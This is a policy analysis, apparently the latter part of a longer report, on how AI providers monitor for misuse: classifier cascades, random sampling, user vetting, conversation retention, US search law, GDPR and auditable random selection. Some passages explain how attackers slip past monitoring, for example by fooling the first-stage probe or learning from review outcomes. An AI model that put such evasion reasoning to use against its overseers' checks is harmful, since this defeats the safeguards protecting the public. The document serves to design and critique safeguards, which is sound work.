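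Random sampling can also find misuse that the software misses, but it is a poor way to find a single rare case. In the earlier example, the software missed one of the ten cases, leaving it among nearly a million unflagged sessions. Reading 1,000 of those at random would take people 167 hours and give them about a one in 1,000 chance of reading the missed one. Random human review at that rate may still deter misuse or reveal a widespread failure.

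It would be better to send a random sample of unflagged traffic to the software that uses more computing power. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier sees only what the probe finds suspicious, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe avoids both. If Anthropic also sent the larger classifier a random 1 percent of the exchanges that the probe had not flagged, that classifier's workload would rise by about 17 percent, and the total computing overhead would rise from about 1 percent to less than 1.2 percent. People would then need to read only what the larger classifier flagged.

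This kind of check can include vetted users at almost no extra cost. It is also the cheapest way to give a trust tier a minimum check rate, but how well it deters misuse still depends on how much of that misuse the classifier detects.

### What vetting costs

A provider must spend time vetting a user before an exemption can save any review time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes what vetting costs, but a simple example shows when an exemption could save more time than vetting takes. Suppose staff spend two hours on each applicant, and the false alarm rate is again 0.1 percent. A customer with 1,000 sessions a year causes about one false alarm, or ten minutes of review, so an exemption would take 12 years to make up for the vetting. Exempting a bank with 500,000 sessions a year would save about 83 hours of review in the first year.

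Exemptions therefore suit large customers if efficiency is the only consideration. When vetting a small customer is worthwhile, the reason is more likely to be that it lets the customer do work the filters would otherwise block.

Renewal also takes staff time. If a provider has 10,000 members and spends half an hour a year rechecking each one, it uses 5,000 hours a year. Reviewers could examine 30,000 flags in that time, about as many as 30 million sessions would produce. Skipping renewal saves that time, but the provider then won't notice when members change jobs or sell their companies.

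Applicants spend time applying and then wait for access. In October 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer applications to its cybersecurity programme within seven business days. Customers who wanted its Mythos model through an outside cloud company had to wait about five more business days after approval. For each service it offers clients, a security company must also confirm six security commitments and get an officer to sign off.

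Vetting delays matter most in an emergency, because a defender who discovers during an attack that they need vetting can't wait a week for a decision. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi was surprised that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had apparently tried to respond to a break-in with the ordinary version of Claude and had not joined the programme.

Vetting also produces false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them attackers, and vetting rejects 90 percent of the attackers and 5 percent of the honest applicants. It keeps out nine attackers and about 500 honest people, so more than 98 percent of those it rejects are honest. The provider can reduce the number of honest people it rejects by reconsidering doubtful cases, but this takes more staff time. Otherwise, the rejected honest applicants lose access to tools they need or go to a competitor.

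Less thorough vetting reduces these costs but also weakens the case for exempting anyone. Helton was approved within days and thought the process was not very robust. Helton also compared it with the checks that banks must carry out on their customers, which add to monitoring rather than replace it. A bank verifies who a customer is, learns what normal activity looks like, and watches high-risk customers more closely.

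### What stored data costs

The disks cost little. If a session averages 20,000 tokens and a token takes about four bytes, a million sessions fill 80 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop. Holding other people's secrets is a larger burden than paying for storage.

If a provider keeps conversations for 30 days, a thief who breaks into its storage for one day could copy a month of them. Halving the retention period would halve that loss but leave less history for detecting slow attacks. Keeping the data in each customer's own cloud account avoids a central store, but every customer must protect its own copy. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic charges nothing for the monitoring, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data.

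Some customers cannot accept storage of their data on any terms. A law firm may have a duty to keep clients' documents from outsiders, and that duty applies even if the provider's staff rarely look at them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that a company's software suppliers could start using Fable 5 before the company had approved it. So even if a hospital refused to use Fable 5, a supplier could still send the model the hospital's data.

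Anthropic also lost business during the dispute over its 30-day rule. According to CX Today, the rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of Anthropic's models. Nobody has published a figure for the lost revenue, but it was probably substantial, because Anthropic began allowing exceptions less than three months after introducing the rule.

### Keeping only a random sample

A provider could store a random 10 percent of sessions and discard the rest. A thief would then find only a tenth as much text. The provider would also have fewer user conversations to search and protect.

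The benefit for professional secrecy is much smaller. The law firm doesn't know in advance which conversations the provider will keep, so it has to assume that any privileged document might be kept. It would probably need the same contracts and client notices as under full storage.

Random storage also makes it harder to spot patterns across sessions. If two sessions reveal an attack only when someone reads them together, the provider has a 1 percent chance of keeping both (0.1 × 0.1). For three sessions, the chance is 0.1 percent. Longer campaigns are easier to recognise from a sample, because an analyst doesn't need every session. The table assumes that any three sessions from a campaign are enough.

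| Sessions in the campaign | Average number stored | Chance that at least three are stored |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 32% |
| 50 | 5 | 89% |
| 200 | 20 | Almost 100% |

Sampling would still reveal a click farm that repeats the same fraud 200 times, but a thief who uses a stolen key for ten sessions in one afternoon has a 35 percent chance of leaving no stored text. Sampling could also remove the middle of a sequence in which each request goes slightly further than the last, and the remaining requests might look unrelated. Storing everything from randomly selected accounts would preserve such sequences for those accounts, but it would lose most links between accounts.

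The provider can recover some of this by keeping every flagged session alongside the random sample. It can also keep records that contain no text, such as the time of each request and the classifier's score. These records would help it spot a sudden change in how someone uses an account, but wouldn't show what the person was trying to do. Neither measure helps much against an attacker whose individual requests all look harmless, and Anthropic wanted full storage because of such attackers.

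### Who pays

The table compares the four arrangements, assuming that automated screening covers everyone unless an exemption removes it. Customers who store and review their own data also take over much of what the table lists under the provider.

| Arrangement | Provider | Ordinary users | Vetted users | People harmed by misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checked alike | Screening, storage and review of flags that are mostly false | False alarms and stored data | The same, with more false alarms if their honest work resembles an attack | Bear the harm from misuse that raises no flag |
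| Vetted users exempt | Vetting and renewal, but less review and storage | False alarms and stored data, and more review if the provider moves its effort to them | Applications, delays and security requirements | Bear the harm from vetting mistakes and stolen trusted accounts |
| Everyone checked at random | Review of a fixed share of use, nearly all of it honest | Some loss of privacy, by chance | The same as ordinary users | Bear the harm from misuse that escapes the draw |
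| Tiers with a minimum check rate | Vetting and renewal, plus random reviews of everyone | A higher chance of review | Applications and delays, plus a lower chance of review | Bear the harm from misuse that escapes the draw, which is likelier inside the tier |

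## Which arrangement will users and the public accept as fair?

Random checks burden people nobody suspects, while trust tiers may shift more of the reviews onto users without trusted status. Either can seem unfair, and a provider that loses public confidence may lose customers or face new laws.

### The case for choosing by chance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and judges usually expect police to have a reason to suspect the particular person they search. In *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment*, the legal scholars Harcourt and Meares (2011) argued that this standard misdescribes police work, because officers mostly suspect people for traits or behavior they share with many others, such as a bulge in a pocket or running away. They proposed that when everyone in a group looks equally suspicious, police should choose whom to search at random.

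An officer who must stop every tenth car has neither a good nor a bad reason to stop a particular driver. The driver loses some time and privacy but avoids "targeting harm", the separate injury of being wrongly singled out. Harcourt and Meares took this idea from the legal scholar Sherry Colb.

Their evidence against discretion includes a study of Los Angeles police stops in 2003 and 2004. Police made more than 4,500 stops per 10,000 Black residents and 1,750 per 10,000 white residents. Yet the Black people they searched were 37 percent less likely to have weapons than the white people searched, which suggests officers searched Black people on weaker grounds.

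Harcourt and Meares also expected checks that fall on everyone to improve, because influential people would complain about bad ones. Banks and law firms that objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule similarly got an alternative, but consumers did not. If large customers faced the same reviews as everyone else, they would have a reason to press for better reviews for everyone.

However, Harcourt and Meares do not support random searches of people who arouse no suspicion. They want courts to set a minimum success rate and would make police compensate the people they searched if a programme fell below it. They cite roadblocks in Indianapolis where police found drug offences in 4.74 percent of stops. In the previous section's example, ten sessions in a million were misuse, or 0.001 percent. At that rate, random checks of all AI users would fail almost any minimum that courts might set.

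Their argument applies more directly to flagged accounts. If software flags 1,000 accounts and reviewers have time for 100, choosing the 100 by lottery prevents reviewers from sparing customers they know. But this lottery can't reach a careful attacker who raises no flags, so a provider would have to justify random checks that include unflagged accounts on other grounds, such as deterrence or measuring what its software misses.

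Random selection is also only as fair as the pool it draws from. Police who put every roadblock in Black neighbourhoods would still mostly stop Black drivers, as Harcourt and Meares acknowledge. An AI provider could make the same mistake by drawing only from free accounts or from users in certain countries. Benin applied the model to immigration checks in *Randomizing Immigration Enforcement* (2013) and expected practical difficulties.

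### Random stops and fixed checkpoints in American law

In November 1976, a patrolman in Delaware stopped a car to check the driver's licence and registration, though he had noticed nothing wrong with the car. He then saw marijuana on the floor. He later said he "wasn't answering any complaints, so I decided to pull them off". In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled the stop unconstitutional.

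The patrolman in *Prouse* picked a car because he felt like it, not by chance, although people often describe the case as one about random stops. The Court objected to this "unbridled discretion" but left room for methods that limit it, such as questioning every driver at a roadblock. Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion, assumed that stopping every tenth car would also be acceptable. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, mocked the idea that a stop becomes reasonable when everyone is stopped, and accused the majority of elevating "misery loves company" into constitutional law.

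The Court also doubted that the stops did much good. Officers would have to stop a great many licensed drivers to find one without a licence. The Court also thought spot checks were unlikely to deter people who already drove unlicensed despite the risk of an ordinary traffic stop. This doubt about deterrence applies less to AI services, because attackers can test the filters in advance but can't easily test a review of stored conversations.

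In *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a drunk-driving checkpoint where police followed written guidelines and stopped every vehicle. In 75 minutes they stopped 126 vehicles, for an average of about 25 seconds each, and arrested two drivers, or 1.6 percent. The Court considered the intrusion slight and the danger serious. It also held that officials, not judges, should choose among reasonable ways of dealing with such public dangers.

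*Sitz* didn't test random selection, since police stopped every driver who reached the checkpoint. Together the two cases suggest that American judges worry less about checks without suspicion if a rule decides who is checked, the check is brief and the harm it prevents is grave.

These cases bind governments, not companies. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a review that Anthropic or OpenAI carries out on its own initiative, though it could apply if a government directed the review. The cases are useful here mainly for seeing how judges have weighed equal treatment against privacy.

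### Searching a bag and reading a conversation

A 25-second stop is a poor guide to how much intrusion an AI user should accept. An airport officer who opens a suitcase sees a few days' clothes for a moment, but a reviewer who opens an AI user's account may see months of questions about an illness, a divorce or a conflict at work, and the provider may keep a copy. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Digital Rummaging* that the Supreme Court has acknowledged that "digital is different", but that Fourth Amendment law has not kept up with digital surveillance.

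Most users regard their chatbot conversations as private. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82 percent considered these conversations sensitive data.

Many users may not know who can read their conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that every provider he studied reserves the right to have people read them. Only Google's Gemini warned users in its interface not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, found in its *Survey* (2026) that only 25 percent of people knew that the government can subpoena AI chats, and that 43 percent knew none of the facts on a list that also included review by the provider's employees.

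Supporters of vetting can argue that vetted users at least consent to it. A security tester applies to Anthropic's programme, learns the conditions and can decline them. An ordinary user has agreed to random checks only by accepting terms of service that few people read.

But consent to vetting has limits too. A tester whose work the filters keep blocking may have little choice but to agree. An employer that enrols its staff consents on their behalf. And conversations often contain information about people who never consented, such as a hospital's patients or a law firm's opponents.

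A provider can make random checks less intrusive by having software screen or summarise the selected conversations before a person reads any, though this won't satisfy a user who objects to any examination at all.

### How people judge security checks

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people react to unequal checks comes from Israel's Ben Gurion Airport. Hasisi and Weisburd (2011), in *Going Beyond Ascribed Identities*, surveyed 308 Jewish and 306 Arab citizens of Israel in August 2008, just after they went through security.

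| | Jewish passengers | Arab passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff opened their suitcase, or a companion's | 10% | 46% |
| Felt that staff treated them differently from others | 13% | 33% |
| Felt humiliated | 5.5% | 19% |
| Said the check made them feel safer on the flight | 88% | 80% |
| Trusted the security inspectors | 85% | 65% |

Most people in both groups trusted the inspectors, including nearly two-thirds of the Arab passengers. The gap in trust between the groups was no longer statistically significant once Hasisi and Weisburd accounted for other factors, including whether staff had opened a suitcase and whether passengers felt profiled, humiliated or intimidated. This suggests that much of the gap came from how staff treated passengers rather than from a general hostility to the state. Ethnicity was still relevant, since staff opened Arab passengers' suitcases almost five times as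 often.

Sixty percent of the people approached for the survey refused to take part, and passengers who already distrusted the inspectors may have noticed more slights. Hasisi and Weisburd acknowledge that only an experiment with randomly assigned procedures could settle the question. They also surveyed 304 foreign travellers, whose trust did not fall when staff opened their suitcases. The same check may offend one person and not another, depending on what they think it implies about them.

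*Closing the Gap*, a later survey of 1,970 passengers at the airport, found that Israeli Muslims were less willing than other passengers to cooperate with security. After the researchers controlled for how fair and legitimate passengers considered the process, Israeli Muslims were more willing to cooperate. An agency that treats a group unfairly may therefore lose help from the people whose help it most needs. An AI provider similarly depends on honest users, for instance to report stolen accounts.

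None of these surveys tested random selection, but a calculation shows how it would redistribute searches. If one passenger in ten belonged to the more heavily searched group, and staff opened suitcases at the rates in the table, they would open about 13 percent overall. Choosing the same number of suitcases at random would raise the majority's rate from 10 to 13 percent and cut the minority's from 46 to 13 percent.

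Equal treatment requires more checks when the aim is deterrence. In the earlier entry-cost example, separate rates for trusted and ordinary users deterred misuse at an average check rate of 12 percent. Checking everyone at 12 percent would take the same effort but would not deter ordinary users, so a provider using a single rate would have to check everyone at 20 percent.

Hasisi and Weisburd suggest making checks less visible, because searches in front of other travellers were especially humiliating. AI providers can easily do this by reviewing stored conversations without telling users. But someone who never learns about a review can't complain about it, so these checks need more outside oversight.

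The wider public also has an interest in monitoring, because misuse can harm people who have never used the service. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged the conversations of a ChatGPT user in Canada. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the case did not meet its threshold of "credible and imminent planning" of serious violence. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

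The following month, a Canadian poll by the Angus Reid Institute (2026) found that 32 percent wanted the law to make AI companies report "potentially illegal" activity, and another 45 percent wanted a duty to report only illegal activity. *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) reported that 77 percent of respondents supported a duty to report suspected violence. They were subscribers to one news site, so they don't represent Canadians in general.

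These results concern what a company does after it detects a problem. More random checks would not have changed the outcome in Tumbler Ridge, because the software had already produced an alert. But the results suggest that many people who value their own privacy still expect providers to watch for serious danger. A monitoring exemption would be hard to defend to these people if an exempt user later hurt someone.

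### Who stays outside the trust tiers

With few exceptions, independent researchers can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's or OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's lowest tier does not cover authorised attacks, and researchers in OpenAI's lowest tier face the same filters on GPT-6.2 Astra as people who never applied.

The companies have understandable reasons. An organisation can require a second person to approve a dangerous test, control the computers its staff use, and dismiss someone who breaks the rules. An individual usually has nobody to do these things. But a person's skill and honesty don't depend on having an employer, and independent researchers find serious flaws.

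Small firms can qualify for more access, but they have to gather more evidence than well-known ones. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which a large software company can demonstrate more easily than a two-person firm. This criterion is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but a much less convincing measure of trustworthiness.

Anthropic may refuse applicants outside the United States because of the law where they operate or the risk that someone could force them to hand over access, neither of which they can change. The risk is real, because even a trustworthy company may have to obey a dishonest government. Still, the operator of a foreign power grid may need the same tools as an American one. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

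Exclusion does less harm if the ordinary service is good enough. Anthropic's generally available models still help anyone review code for security, fix known flaws and look for new ones in their own software. Exclusion most hurts people whose legitimate work resembles an attack and who have no institution to vouch for it.

A provider could offer some users with weaker credentials closer monitoring instead of refusing them. In the entry-cost example, making a false identity cheaper to obtain raised the check rate needed for trusted users from 10 to 16 percent. An independent researcher with weaker credentials could accept the higher rate in return for fewer refusals. This wouldn't be safe for the most dangerous tools, because a single missed attack could do too much damage.

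Exemptions from storage raise a different objection, because they depend on the kind of customer and not on how sensitive the information is. A hospital with zero data retention can discuss a patient's diagnosis with a model and leave nothing in the provider's records. If the patient asks the same model about the diagnosis on a consumer plan, the provider stores the conversation. The patient has at least as strong an interest in keeping the diagnosis private, but only the hospital has compliance staff who can negotiate an exemption.

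### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers providers that offer services to people in the EU, even if they are based elsewhere. It permits monitoring for safety but requires providers to justify each part of it.

A provider first needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is a poor fit because people must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and an attacker would. "Legitimate interests" is a more natural basis. The provider must show that it has a genuine purpose, that processing the data is necessary for that purpose, and that users' rights don't outweigh it. If a user objects, the provider must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

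Under the necessity test, a provider that wants human reviewers to read randomly chosen conversations from users nobody suspects should be able to explain why software alone, or a smaller sample, would not be enough. It could answer that random reviews are the only way to estimate how much misuse its software misses, but this justifies only a sample large enough to make that estimate.

The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping safety records, but it requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to delete data they no longer need. Keeping records for thirty days to detect slow attacks is easier to defend than keeping them indefinitely. Christakis found that providers may keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. A provider would have to show why a review that found nothing wrong justifies keeping a chat for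 three years.

The GDPR gives stronger protection to some information, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Companies generally can't process it unless a further condition applies, and a legitimate interest isn't one of those conditions. AI conversations often contain such information. Vetting users can create the same problem, because a selfie becomes specially protected biometric data when software uses it to confirm who someone is.

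The provider must also tell users why it processes their data and how long it keeps that data. The GDPR doesn't expressly require the provider to publish a check rate. Large-scale monitoring will probably require a formal assessment of the risks to users before it begins. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Closing an account that someone's business depends on could be such a decision, which is another reason to have a person confirm flags before a ban.

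Keeping the text in a customer's own storage makes some of these duties easier to meet, but software still processes the text there, so someone must justify the processing, tell people about it and answer their objections.

### What providers can disclose without helping attackers

A provider could publish accurate information about its checks and still mislead users, for example by announcing a check rate without disclosing that it exempts its largest customers. Users need evidence about how the checks work, but some of that evidence would also help attackers.

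| Information | How it could help an attacker | Safer way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Check rate for each tier | Shows which tier gets fewer checks | Publish it, provided that the cost of entry and the remaining checks still deter misuse |
| Detection rate for each kind of misuse | Shows which misuse is likely to escape | Give it to an outside auditor |
| Notice that a review found nothing wrong | Shows that a disguise worked | Publish yearly totals, or tell users after a long delay |
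| Reason for a ban | Shows which request gave the attacker away | Name the rule broken and let an independent reviewer see the evidence |
| Reason for rejecting an applicant | Helps an impostor prepare a better application | Name the general ground and let an independent reviewer see the details |

The third row shows a danger specific to openness about random checks. An attacker who was misusing the service during the review learns that the reviewer didn't notice, and can safely repeat the method.

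Users also have reason to doubt that selection is random. Schneier (2013), in *TSA Considering Implementing Randomized Security*, praised a plan for devices that would randomly assign airport passengers to lines, calling it "free from bias or profiling". Several readers replied that they didn't trust such devices. One described a large Sikh family at a Canadian airport whose members kept getting unlucky results. Such stories prove little, since people remember striking coincidences. But if a device randomly selects 10 percent of passengers, it will pick every member of a given family of five only one time in 100,000.

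An AI provider could prove that its selection was random without revealing whom it selected:

1. At the end of each month, the provider lists every account used that month and chooses a secret number. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of both, a short code that reveals neither but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. A public lottery then produces a number that the provider can't influence.
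3. A published formula combines the two numbers with each account's identifier and picks, say, 2 percent of accounts.
4. An auditor receives the list and the secret number, compares them with the fingerprint and repeats the calculation.

Attackers can't work out whether the formula picked them because they don't know the secret number. The provider can't control who is picked because it fixed that number before the lottery. It could still leave favoured customers off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with billing records. The method also can't show whether reviewers did their work properly. The auditor could test that by staging cases of misuse.

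Appeals matter most to people who lose an account or fail vetting. When OpenAI's filters mistakenly block an approved user's defensive work, the company asks the user to send its support staff the error message and a short description of the task. Anthropic's description of its Cyber Verification Program explains why the company may refuse, narrow or withdraw access, but doesn't describe a way to appeal. If Anthropic refused an applicant because it couldn't verify a small firm, the applicant might be able to correct the mistake if a different reviewer looked at the file.

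Attackers will appeal too, partly to learn what exposed them. A provider can limit this by accepting one appeal per case and requiring proof of identity, although honest users who need anonymity may then not appeal. The provider could also compensate customers it wrongly suspends, as Harcourt and Meares proposed for people whom police wrongly search. They warned that some people might try to get searched for the money, so a modest credit for lost service would be safer than a large payment.

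Outside auditors can examine what the public can't safely see, including detection rates and whether false alarms are more common for certain countries or languages. They can do most of this with logs and staged cases, without reading more private conversations. Auditors a provider can hire and dismiss are less convincing than a regulator with legal powers. After Tumbler Ridge, no Canadian regulator had the power to scrutinise OpenAI's decision not to call the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.
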